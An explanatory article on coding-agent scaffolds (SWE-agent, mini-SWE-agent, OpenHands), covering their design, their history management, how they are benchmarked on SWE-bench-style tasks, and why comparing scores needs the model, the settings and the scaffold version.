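# Open-source coding-agent scaffolds (SWE-agent, OpenHands, Aider) and how to compare them fairly

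## What is a coding-agent scaffold, and how is a coding agent scored?

A coding agent is a program that changes software on request. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the project's tests and returns the changed code. It consists of a large language model and a scaffold. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The scaffold is all the software around the model that turns its text into actions on code. SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider are open-source scaffolds, so anyone can read their code and connect them to a model of their choice. Claude Code and Codex are the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models.

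Many researchers write "harness" where others write "scaffold". *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both names for the same layer. This layer gives the model standing instructions that set out its role and limits, offers it a set of tools, executes the actions it requests, and selects which part of the history to send back to it. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) extends "harness" to a "system harness", which splits a large goal into tasks and assigns them to several agents. Current benchmarks cover only the inner layer, which works on one task at a time.

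Strictly speaking, an agent is one model in one scaffold with one set of settings. The settings include limits on time and text and, for many current models, the reasoning effort, which controls how much computation goes into an answer. For example, the model GPT-6 Astra running in Codex at high effort is one agent, and changing the effort makes it a different agent.

### One small bug, step by step

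Suppose a repository (a project's files together with their history) contains a Python function, `average`, which adds up a list of numbers and divides by the list's length. An empty list has length zero, so Python stops with a division error. The maintainers want the function to return 0 instead, and their test for this fails. A user types, "`average` crashes on an empty list; it should return 0."

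Before the loop begins, the scaffold puts its preamble in front of this request. The preamble consists of the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and the tool definitions, which describe each action the model may request and the format it must use. A request in that format is a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "run a command" and the command itself.

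1. The scaffold sends the preamble and the request to the model. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the call and its output, including the division error, to the history.
2. The scaffold sends everything again, now a little longer. The model asks to read the file that contains `average`, and the scaffold adds the file's text to the history.
3. The model asks for an edit: above the division, insert a line that returns 0 if the list is empty. The scaffold changes the file and reports that the edit worked.
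4. The model asks for the tests again. They all pass.
5. The model replies with a short summary and no tool call. The scaffold treats this as the end and stops.

Each pass through the loop, called a step, consists of one call to the model, the action the model requests, and the result the scaffold feeds back. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task. Ben Sghaier and colleagues print a trajectory from Qwen Code, a scaffold for the Qwen family of models, in which the agent confirms the failing test, reads the relevant files, patches them, and tests again. Harder tasks take far more steps. On the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), the median attempt took between 33 and 166 steps depending on the model, and the number of steps had little relation to the score.

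A scaffold also needs a stopping rule for attempts that the agent doesn't finish. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave each task 50 minutes and graded whatever change existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 attempts, 65 of which still passed. If every timeout had counted as a failure, the same model in the same scaffold would have scored about ten percentage points lower.

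### Why long trajectories cost so much

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word, and providers charge by the token. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the history at every step. If the preamble and the task take P tokens and each step adds d more, the scaffold sends P + (k − 1)d tokens at step k and nP + d·n(n − 1)/2 tokens over n steps. With illustrative values of 5,000 for P and 2,000 for d, a five-step repair sends 45,000 tokens, and a repair with ten times as many steps sends 2.7 million, which is sixty times as many tokens.

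Most of that input is repetition. The agent sends 103,000 tokens at step 50, and 101,000 of them were already sent at step 49. Providers can store their processing of a repeated beginning and charge less for it the next time. Text billed this way is called cached input. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* prices fresh input, cached input, writing to the cache and output separately, and warns that the share of input served from the cache can vary a good deal with how a provider routes requests. Token limits also need to distinguish cached from uncached tokens. The research group Epoch AI allows 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached ones per task in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

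A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, also limits the length of the history. When a trajectory is about to exceed this limit, the scaffold has to drop or summarise part of it. This context management does not come up in the five-step example, but in a trajectory of 150 steps it can determine whether the model still has the error message it set out to fix.

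### How a benchmark turns a change into a score

The usual scoring method goes back to SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 whose builders collected repairs that people had already made. In each case someone had reported a fault in an open-source Python project on the code-hosting site GitHub (such a report is an issue), and a developer had fixed it with a pull request, a proposed change that also brought tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository at a fixed commit, the saved snapshot from just before the fix. It never sees the tests. When the agent has finished, the benchmark's software runs two sets of them on the changed code:

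- tests that failed before the developer's fix and must now pass, which the benchmark's data label FAIL_TO_PASS;
- tests that passed before the fix and must still pass, labelled PASS_TO_PASS.

The agent resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes, so a change that passes nine tests out of ten gets no credit. The resolve rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves.

To turn the `average` bug into a task of this kind, a benchmark designer would remove the failing test from the repository and keep it for grading. An existing test, say that the average of 2 and 4 is 3, would go into the second set. That test would catch an agent that passed the hidden test by making the function return 0 for every list. The wording of the issue matters just as much. If the user had written only that the function crashes, an agent might reasonably have made it return "no value" instead of 0, and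 the hidden test would have rejected the repair.

Dan and colleagues say that, ideally, every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Nobody can list all the solutions to check this directly, so for each of their tasks they confirmed only that the developer's own fix passes and an empty change fails. A pass also doesn't mean that a project would accept the work, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found with the help of four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark.

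### Three families of benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, made the method standard. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. They come from 12 Python projects, and Epoch AI judges that most would take an engineer less than an hour.

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its public set had 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the developers' fixes often change several files. Each task comes with a human-written specification that includes requirements and the names of any new interfaces. Grading works as in SWE-bench.

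According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment (a packaged, isolated computer system) and a test script. The task doesn't have to come from a GitHub issue or require a code change. Tasks in the Terminal-Bench team's version 3.0 required agents to produce database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and music scores as well as source code. A good score is therefore evidence of general command-line skill, and only partly of skill at repairing a codebase.

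### Where the benchmarks stand

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know what caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved reliably and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, which means those tasks were in the models' training data.

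The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In October Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 tasks, removed 89, and released the remaining 642 as a new version. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolves all but four of those (99.4%).

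This leaves little room to compare scaffolds with the strongest models. A better scaffold could raise that resolve rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, and Claude Fable 5.1, in second place, is only two tasks behind. Weaker models, which score as low as 87.2%, still have room to improve on the repaired benchmark. On a "Hard" selection of 51 tasks, the same agents score from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task accounts for almost two percentage points.

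A Terminal-Bench score means very little without its version number, because the tasks and time limits have changed between versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May for version 2.1. Version 3.0 kept the benchmark difficult with 74 harder tasks, and Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8% on it, down from 83.8% on version 2.1. Version 4.0, in August, removed eight tasks and gave agents a flat eight hours for each of the others. The top score on version 4.1, which has 66 tasks, is 71.2%, according to a listing on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), which the company has kept up to date. The rise from about 34% is partly due to newer models and partly to different tasks and longer time limits.

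Top scores on newer benchmarks are further from 100%, partly because these benchmarks require more than passing tests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. Its graders apply criteria for whether a maintainer would merge a change, and a change that fails a blocking criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Pigott's tasks, published in November, are change requests that practising engineers wrote for large, unfamiliar codebases. The same two models lead there with 67.3% and 63.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Both benchmarks award partial credit, so their percentages are not resolve rates and are not comparable with the figures for SWE-Bench Pro.

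### A row names a model, but the score belongs to an agent

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each without naming a scaffold for either, and many other announcements and leaderboards also omit the scaffold. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl, argue that an entry of the form "Model M, 65%" describes a whole system, though readers naturally take the number as a fact about the model. They cite Terminal-Bench leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine scaffolds from nine organisations. The scores range from 58.0% to 79.8%, and the lowest is for Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's own developer.

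These rows do not isolate the effect of the scaffold, because a leaderboard is not a controlled experiment. Gorinova and colleagues acknowledge that a different effort setting can change a result while the model's name stays the same. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, but it changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown. Both cases show that a model's name alone does not determine its score.

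Dan and colleagues avoid the mistake by listing the model, effort and scaffold in every row of their table, but the rows are still hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% at extra-high effort in Claude Code, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.2% at high effort in mini-swe-agent, a much smaller scaffold. These two rows alone are not enough to tell how much of the 12.2-point difference comes from the model.

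## How does SWE-agent work, and what does its smaller successor leave out?

The mini-swe-agent in the last of those rows is the successor to SWE-agent, a larger program built at Princeton University in 2024. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed it around the idea, argued in *SWE-agent*, that a language model is a new kind of computer user and works better with software designed for it. People can write code in a bare Linux shell, where they type commands and read the text that comes back, but most prefer an editor that scrolls, highlights and marks mistakes. The models of the time could not operate a graphical editor, and they could not skim. A person can ignore the irrelevant parts of a screen, but a model has to process every line, and distracting text can make its answers worse.

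Yang and colleagues called their alternative the agent-computer interface. It is the part of the scaffold that determines which commands the model can give and how the results come back to it. They kept the model fixed and changed only this interface, partly by reading trajectories to see where the agent got stuck. Four rules came out of that work:

- A command should have few options and short documentation.
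- One command should complete a whole operation, such as changing several lines.
- Feedback should be informative but brief.
- The interface should block common mistakes before they spread.

### The commands and the reasons for them

SWE-agent keeps the ordinary shell commands and adds ten of its own, four of which make up a file viewer. The usual shell command for reading a file, `cat`, prints the whole file, which can fill the context window with code unrelated to the bug. SWE-agent's `open` shows at most 100 lines, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model moves through the file with `goto`, `scroll_up` and `scroll_down`. The scaffold tracks the position, so the model doesn't have to work out which line numbers come next.

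SWE-agent has three search commands, one each for finding a file by name, text within one file, and text across a directory. The directory search lists only the files that contain a match and the number of matches in each, whereas the shell's `grep` can return pages of matching lines. The project's documentation, SWE-agent's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, explains that showing more context around each match confused the model. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. This keeps the history short but requires another call to the model.

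Editing needed the most help. In a plain shell, a model can overwrite a whole file to change one line, or it can use `sed`, a tool for automated text substitution that is awkward for changes of several lines. Neither method displays the result. SWE-agent's `edit` command replaces a range of lines in the open file and then shows the new version. (A companion command, `create`, makes a new file.)

After each edit to a Python file, SWE-agent runs flake8, a linter that looks for errors in code without executing it. Flake8 is set to check only for serious errors such as broken syntax, bad indentation and undefined names. If it finds one, SWE-agent undoes the edit and sends the model the error, the edited code and the original code. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message. The model might misdiagnose its mistake if it didn't see the error, and it repeated the same command more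 often if it didn't see the attempted edit. Without the original code, it had to rely on copies from several steps earlier.

The check can reject the first step of a valid change. If the model removes an argument from a function's signature while the body still uses it, flake8 reports an undefined name and the scaffold rejects the edit. The model has to change the body first, or change both in one edit.

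Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so SWE-agent adds a message saying that the command ran successfully and produced no output. In the history, it keeps only the five most recent results in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line, which saves tokens and removes old copies of files that the agent has since changed. The model's own reasoning and commands stay. The tenth command, `submit`, ends the attempt and turns the edits into a patch, a file listing the changed lines.

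### The example bug in SWE-agent

In the benchmark version of the `average` bug, the agent has the issue but not the failing test. Suppose the function is on lines 41 and 42 of `stats.py`. At each step, the model writes a short thought and then one command.

1. The model enters `create reproduce.py`, and the scaffold opens an empty file.
2. With `edit`, the model adds two lines that import `average` and call it on an empty list. flake8 finds no fault, so the scaffold keeps the edit and displays the file.
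3. The model runs the script. Python prints the division error and its location, line 42 of `stats.py`.
4. The command `open stats.py 42` brings up a window that includes that line.
5. The model replaces line 42 but leaves out a colon. The scaffold undoes the edit and returns the three-part error message.
6. The model tries again, and this edit passes the check:

```
edit 42:42
    if len(numbers) == 0:
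        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
end_of_edit
```

7. The model runs its script again. The script has nothing to print, so the scaffold sends the sentence about empty output.
8. The model deletes the script with the ordinary shell command `rm`. By this point the scaffold has reduced the results of steps 1 and 2 to one line each.
9. The model enters `submit`.

In SWE-agent's main experiment, 156 of the 286 successful trajectories began by creating a file, editing it and running it. The median successful trajectory took 12 steps.

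### What the 2024 experiments found

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, or 12.47%. The best earlier result was 3.8%, from a non-interactive retrieval method in which a search algorithm picks the files that best match the issue and the model writes a patch in one go, without running anything.

That comparison changes the model as well as the method, because the 3.8% belongs to Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.31% with retrieval, so its own score rose more than ninefold with SWE-agent, while Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 10.46%. GPT-4 Turbo trailed Opus with retrieval but beat it with SWE-agent, whose interface Yang and colleagues had developed on GPT-4 Turbo. The average cost of a task that GPT-4 Turbo solved also rose, from $0.13 to $1.59.

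A better test of the interface compares SWE-agent with an agent that works in the same kind of loop but has only the standard shell. Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They also ran an ablation, in which they removed or changed one feature at a time.

| Version, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Resolve rate | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% | – |
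| `edit` without the syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| Shell only, with a demonstration | 11.0% | −7.0 |
| Shell only, no demonstration | 7.3% | −10.7 |

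The demonstration is a complete trajectory of a solved task, which the scaffold places before the new task. In the paper's headline comparison, SWE-agent has a demonstration and the shell agent does not, and SWE-agent wins by 10.7 percentage points. The gain is 7.0 points when both have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does.

The `edit` command seems to matter most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the bare shell, even with its viewer and search commands. The search experiments are perhaps the best evidence for the idea behind the interface. Yang and colleagues modelled one version of search on the way human editors step through matches one at a time, and it did worse than having no search commands at all. The agent tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context.

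Each task here is worth a third of a point, so the two smallest losses in the table are five and seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 tasks lost by removing `edit`.

Some settings also suited one model more than the other. In tests on 37 development tasks, enlarging the viewer from 100 to 200 lines cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 15.1% to 10.8%, but Claude 3 Opus's only from 8.1% to 7.1%. Comparing two models on an interface tuned on one of them is therefore not a neutral test.

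The trajectories also show that the models of 2024 badly needed a safe way to edit. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's trajectories contained at least one edit that the scaffold rejected. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one rejection. Yang and colleagues used another model to classify the failures on SWE-bench Lite, and it attributed 23.4% of them to a series of failed edits. Another 52.0% were wrong or overly narrow solutions, which a better editor would probably not have helped much. These figures describe models from early 2024, and only component experiments on newer models can show which features still matter.

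### mini-SWE-agent

By 2025, SWE-agent's developers doubted that it needed most of its specialized tools. In the README for its successor, Mini SWE Agent, they ask, "What if our agent was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well?" Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python, with a little more code for connecting to the model and executing commands. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell, so it leaves out SWE-agent's viewer, search commands, and `edit` command with its syntax check.

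The mini-swe-agent scaffold queries the model, extracts a bash command from the reply, executes it, appends the output to the history and repeats until the task is complete (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). It doesn't depend on tool calls, so it can run models that don't support them.

On the example bug, the model might issue these three commands, one per step:

```
cd /repo && python -c "from stats import average; average([])"
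cd /repo && sed -n '35,50p' stats.py
cd /repo && sed -i '42i\    if not numbers:\n        return 0' stats.py
```

The first command reproduces the error, the second prints the lines around the function, and the third inserts the repair above line 42. GPT-4 Turbo had trouble with commands like the third. The model has to get the line number, indentation and escape characters right, and the command prints nothing to confirm the change. The model can detect a mistake only by reading the file or running the code again.

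mini-SWE-agent runs every command in a fresh process, so each one begins with `cd /repo`. SWE-agent kept one shell session open throughout an attempt. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, this meant that the scaffold could not reliably tell when a command had finished, a bad command could kill the session, and interrupting a command could garble the output of later ones. Separate processes avoid these problems, but a change of directory or a new environment variable (a named setting that programs read) no longer carries over to the next command, so the model has to repeat it each time. The developers say some models do this without being told.

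The history is just as simple. The scaffold adds each step to the end and never shortens or rewrites anything, so a saved trajectory is an exact copy of what the model received. This makes debugging easier and the trajectories convenient for training other models. The history gets long, but the price difference may be smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, a linear history sends 103,000 tokens at step 50, but only 2,000 of them are new. If SWE-agent's method cuts each old step to 200 tokens, it sends only 23,800. But each time it shortens a result, it changes the text before the last five steps, so about 10,200 of those tokens no longer match the provider's cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, the two methods cost about the same at that step, and shortening becomes cheaper only in longer trajectories.

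The SWE-agent team says it dropped most of the special tools because models had become capable enough to work without them. With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent resolves 74% of SWE-bench Verified, which shows that a strong model can navigate and edit a repository using only a shell. This score is not comparable with the 12.47% from 2024 because both the model and the tasks are different.

Dan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran the same models in mini-SWE-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, two scaffolds with dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3 resolved 95.6% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, 96.6% in Pi and 96.4% in OpenCode, and none of the differences is statistically significant. In 2024, by contrast, SWE-agent's special interface had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 11.0% to 18.0%. The newer result fits the developers' argument but doesn't settle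 it, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better scaffold to show an advantage.

Because the scaffold needs only bash, it requires no installation inside the test environment, and developers can move it into a container by replacing one function call. The team recommends it to researchers who train models and don't want them to overfit to one elaborate set of tools. It also serves as a simple baseline for comparing models, and SWE-bench maintains a leaderboard on which every model runs in this scaffold.

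mini-SWE-agent's developers deliberately removed most of the features it still lacks. It doesn't check edits and, by default, can't shorten a history that outgrows the context window. Shortening the history mattered more with GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window than with the million-token windows Dan and colleagues gave their models. Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold's default settings kill any command after 30 seconds, so a model has to run a long test suite in the background and wait for it. Working only through bash can also use more tokens. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold.

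SWE-agent is still better than its smaller successor for studying interfaces, because its prompts, commands and rule for shortening the history are all in a single configuration file. A researcher can change one without changing the others.

### Current releases

SWE-agent is still available, but its development has slowed sharply. Version 1.0, released in February 2025, reorganised the tools into interchangeable bundles, made it possible to run many attempts in parallel and added support for a wide range of models (SWE-agent, 2025). According to DEV.co's *SWE-agent*, the latest release is version 1.1.0 from May 22, 2025. The repository received an update as recently as July 7, 2026, but the developers now focus on mini-SWE-agent and recommend it for new projects.

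mini-SWE-agent is under active development. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, date that release to May 21, 2026 and still label the software "alpha", a term for an early stage of development. By October it had reached at least version 2.4.6, the one Dan and colleagues used. Version 2 differs enough from version 1 that the developers provide a migration guide and keep the old code on a separate branch, so "mini-SWE-agent" on a leaderboard can refer to either.

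## How does OpenHands work, and what did its redesign change?

OpenHands appeared in the same year as SWE-agent, under the name OpenDevin, and was first inspired by Cognition's Devin. It grew into a family of programs around one agent, whereas SWE-agent's developers ended up with a smaller program. In *OpenHands*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to build an open platform for agents that work as a human developer does, by writing code, using a command line and browsing the web.

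### The platform of 2024

The original design has three parts. The agent chooses the next action, the runtime executes it, and the event stream keeps a chronological record. Each event in the record is either an action, such as a shell command, or an observation, such as the command's output or a message from the user.

An agent needs little more than a function called `step`, which takes the record of events so far and returns the next action. In Wang and colleagues' minimal example, `step` turns past events into messages, sends them to the model, and reads the reply as a shell command, Python code, a browser instruction, a message to the user or a signal to finish. A developer can write a new agent by changing this function without changing the runtime. The platform came with more than ten agents, and one agent could hand part of a task to another.

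The runtime starts a Docker container for every session. A small server inside the container passes each action to a bash shell, a Python session or a Chromium browser, and sends back the result. OpenHands can add this server to any Docker image, so a benchmark can use its own environment.

The default agent, CodeActAgent, acts mainly by writing shell commands and Python. Wang and colleagues added ready-made functions only for tasks that a model could not easily code itself, such as replacing specific lines of a file. They adapted the editing functions from SWE-agent and Aider, so the designs of the three scaffolds have never been fully independent.

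CodeActAgent resolved 26.0% of SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an average cost of $1.10 per task, and 22.0% with GPT-4o, at $1.72. SWE-agent resolved 18.0% of the same tasks, but with GPT-4 Turbo, so these figures don't show which scaffold is better. OpenHands was also built for tasks outside software engineering. With the same system prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 15.3% of the web tasks in WebArena, by passing them to a browsing agent, and correctly answered 52.0% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

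### What was wrong with the first version

The developers call this first architecture V0. Its replacement, V1, is built on the Software Agent SDK, a software development kit (a library for building other programs) that they published in November 2025. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the redesign to decisions that had suited a fast-moving prototype.

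One of these was the mandatory sandbox. The agent and the container were separate processes, so one could crash while the other kept running, which corrupted the session. Some users wanted the agent to work directly on their own machines, so the developers had to write exceptions and duplicate the tools to support this.

V0 had more than 140 settings, spread over 15 classes and 2,800 lines of code. The command line, the website and the GitHub integration each changed values in a different order, and two runs with identical parameters could behave slightly differently. This is probably V0's worst fault for benchmarking, because a researcher could copy every parameter from someone else's experiment and still not reproduce the agent's behavior.

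V0 also kept the agent, the applications and the benchmark code in one repository. As a result, the product included libraries that only the benchmarks needed, and the agent's code contained workarounds for particular benchmarks. In a blog post about their plans for V1, the OpenHands developers said their Docker image was almost 10 GB. Their command-line tool took several minutes to install, partly because it also installed unrelated software such as a YouTube library.

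### What V1 does instead

V1 divides the code into four Python packages. The `sdk` package defines the agent, the connection to the model and the event system, and `tools` contains the agent's tools. The `workspace` package provides environments for the agent to work in, such as a Docker container, and `agent_server` lets other programs run the agent over a network. The benchmark code is in a separate repository.

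A developer creates an agent by specifying its model, tools and other options. The SDK checks this configuration once, and after that nothing can alter it. Everything that changes during a task is kept in a single object, the conversation state, which consists of some status fields and an append-only log of events.

The sandbox is now optional. By default, the agent and its tools run in one process on the user's own machine. A developer who wants isolation can pass in a Docker workspace instead of a folder without changing the rest of the program. Without a container, the agent can damage the user's files, so the SDK can have the model rate the risk of each tool call, and can require the user's approval before a risky call runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are inconsistent and that a malicious prompt can manipulate them.

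In *Introducing the OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, Neubig builds an agent with just three tools (a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker) and describes it as essentially the one the team uses for leaderboards. But OpenHands doesn't necessarily give every model the same interface. If a model doesn't support tool calls, the SDK writes the tool definitions into the prompt and searches the reply for tool calls in the right format. For GPT-5 models, the OpenHands documentation offers a preset that replaces the file editor with a tool for applying patches. Developers have to choose this preset, so a GPT-5 score "in OpenHands" could come from either tool.

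### The example bug as a log of events

With Neubig's three tools, an attempt at the `average` bug might leave this log:

| No. | Event | Content |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | System prompt | Standing instructions and tool definitions |
| 1 | Message | The issue |
| 2 | Action | Terminal: call `average` on an empty list |
| 3 | Observation | Division error, line 42 of `stats.py` |
| 4 | Action | File editor: show `stats.py` |
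| 5 | Observation | The text of the file |
| 6 | Action | File editor: return 0 for an empty list |
| 7 | Observation | The edit succeeded |
| 8 | Action | Terminal: call `average` again and print the result |
| 9 | Observation | 0 |
| 10 | Message | A short summary of the repair |

The SDK checks the arguments of each tool call before executing it. If the model left out the file name in event 6, the SDK would log an error and send it to the model, which could then try again. This check covers the form of the request, whereas SWE-agent's linter checks the edited code. According to the OpenHands documentation, when the whole conversation fails, the SDK logs a different kind of event, which ends the run and is not sent to the model.

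If the developer turns on saving, the SDK writes each event to its own file as it happens, and writes the status fields and configuration to `base_state.json`. The example would produce eleven event files. Together they contain the same trajectory that V0 stored in one file, according to the OpenHands guide to saving conversations.

### How the condenser shortens the history

In a long attempt, the condenser replaces old events with a summary. Under the defaults in the OpenHands documentation, it does this once the history exceeds 120 events. It keeps the first four events and the most recent 55, and a model summarises the rest. The agent's model then sees 60 events, including the summary. In the example, the first four events include the original division error, so the agent would still have it in full.

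A step usually adds two events, the tool call and its result, so the first summary comes after about 60 steps and later ones about every 30. Unlike SWE-agent, OpenHands leaves earlier text unchanged between summaries, so most steps can still use cached input. The summaries also limit the length of the history, so total tokens now grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square.

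*OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents* (Smith, 2025) compared the agent with and without a condenser on part of SWE-bench Verified. The condenser's summary is meant to preserve the user's goal, the progress so far, the remaining work, and details such as important files and failing tests. With the condenser, the cost per step eventually fell to less than half of the baseline, and the agent resolved 54% of the tasks, compared with 53% without it. This suggests that condensing did not greatly reduce accuracy, though a one-point difference is too small to show an improvement.

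The condenser complicates the definition of an agent as one model in one scaffold. Developers often have a cheaper model write the summaries, so a long attempt can depend on two models. Developers also choose whether to give an agent a condenser at all.

### What the log can replay

The condenser keeps the full log and adds an event that lists what to leave out of the model's history and where to put the summary. A researcher can therefore read the complete trajectory and reconstruct the shorter history that the model received at a given step. For example, they can check whether a failing test was missing from that history because the summary omitted it.

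Wang and colleagues call this "deterministic replay", meaning that the same log always rebuilds the same conversation state. The SDK uses it to resume a task after a crash. A researcher can also re-execute the recorded commands, given the same starting repository and container.

Replay reuses the model's old answers. If a researcher instead restores the conversation to event 5 and lets the agent continue, the model may choose a different edit, and everything after that can differ too. Saved logs therefore make a result easier to inspect, but researchers have to run the agent again to learn how much the score varies.

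### Failures, overhead and scores

V0 and V1 served users side by side for 15 days. Excluding errors by model providers, Wang and colleagues found 78.0 failures per 1,000 conversations in V0's logs and 30.0 in V1's, a reduction of 61%. In V0, 43.0 per 1,000 were authentication failures between its own components, and another 18.8 came from runtimes that weren't ready in time. V1 had neither kind of failure because it runs the agent and its tools together. Most of its remaining failures came from a condenser bug, which the developers have since fixed. This was a product rollout, not a randomised experiment, so the two groups of users may have differed, but that would hardly explain why whole categories of failure disappeared.

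Logging every event adds almost no delay. Wang and colleagues tested the storage code on 39,870 events from 433 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Crash recovery time is also negligible. They report it as under 20 milliseconds in the text, but their table lists 32.1 milliseconds for the longest attempt, which had 358 events. The attempts averaged 92 events, below the condenser's default threshold, so many attempts at this benchmark would never trigger it.

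The most useful result for comparing scaffolds is a test of two models in both versions on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | V0 | V1 | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 72.8% | +8.2 |

The newer model, Sonnet 4.5, looks worse than its predecessor in V0 but better in V1. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. V1 supports this mode, and adding it to V0 would have taken a lot of work. They don't report a V1 score for Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the rest of the redesign.

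They also tested 14 models on five benchmarks. These were the two best results on each:

| Benchmark and type of work | Best in OpenHands | Second in OpenHands | Best published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing issues | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.6% | GPT-5.4, 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Commit0, writing a library from scratch | GPT-5.4, 56.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 56.2% | 12.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, front-end work | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, 41.8% | – |
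| SWT-Bench, writing tests | Claude Opus 4.6, 78.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 78.5% | 84.0% |
| GAIA, finding information | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.0% | GPT-5.4, 78.8% | 74.6% |

Wang and colleagues claim the best result on three of the five benchmarks. For one of these, SWE-bench Multimodal, nobody had published a score on the same test set. Their text also says GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% on Commit0, clearly ahead of second place, but the table shows a tie at 56.2%. These figures match 10/16 and 9/16, so they may differ by a single task in a set of 16. The other systems generally used different models, and some combined several, so the last column can't be used to judge the scaffold.

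### Which program is "OpenHands"?

A score from 2024 and a score from 2026 can both carry the name OpenHands although the code underneath is almost entirely different. V0 now survives as an archived repository. Even "version 1.0.0" is ambiguous, because piwheels' *openhands* dates that release of the command-line tool to October 10, 2025, and the OpenHands changelog dates the main application's to December 16. Today the project has several products, all of which run on the SDK and have their own version numbers:

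- The SDK contains the agent itself. By mid-October 2026 the newest release on PyPI's *openhands-sdk*, its page in the public index of Python packages, was 1.55.1.
- The command-line tool had reached 1.14.0 by early April, according to ecosyste.ms' *openhands*. The OpenHands documentation now lists it as no longer actively maintained.
- Agent Canvas is the browser interface that the project recommends for local use. OpenHands' *Agent Canvas 1.17.0* (2026) dates that release to September 9.
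- OpenHands Enterprise is the edition that companies run on their own servers, and the hosted service, OpenHands Cloud, runs the same application. OpenHands (2026) released Enterprise 0.103.0 on November 6.

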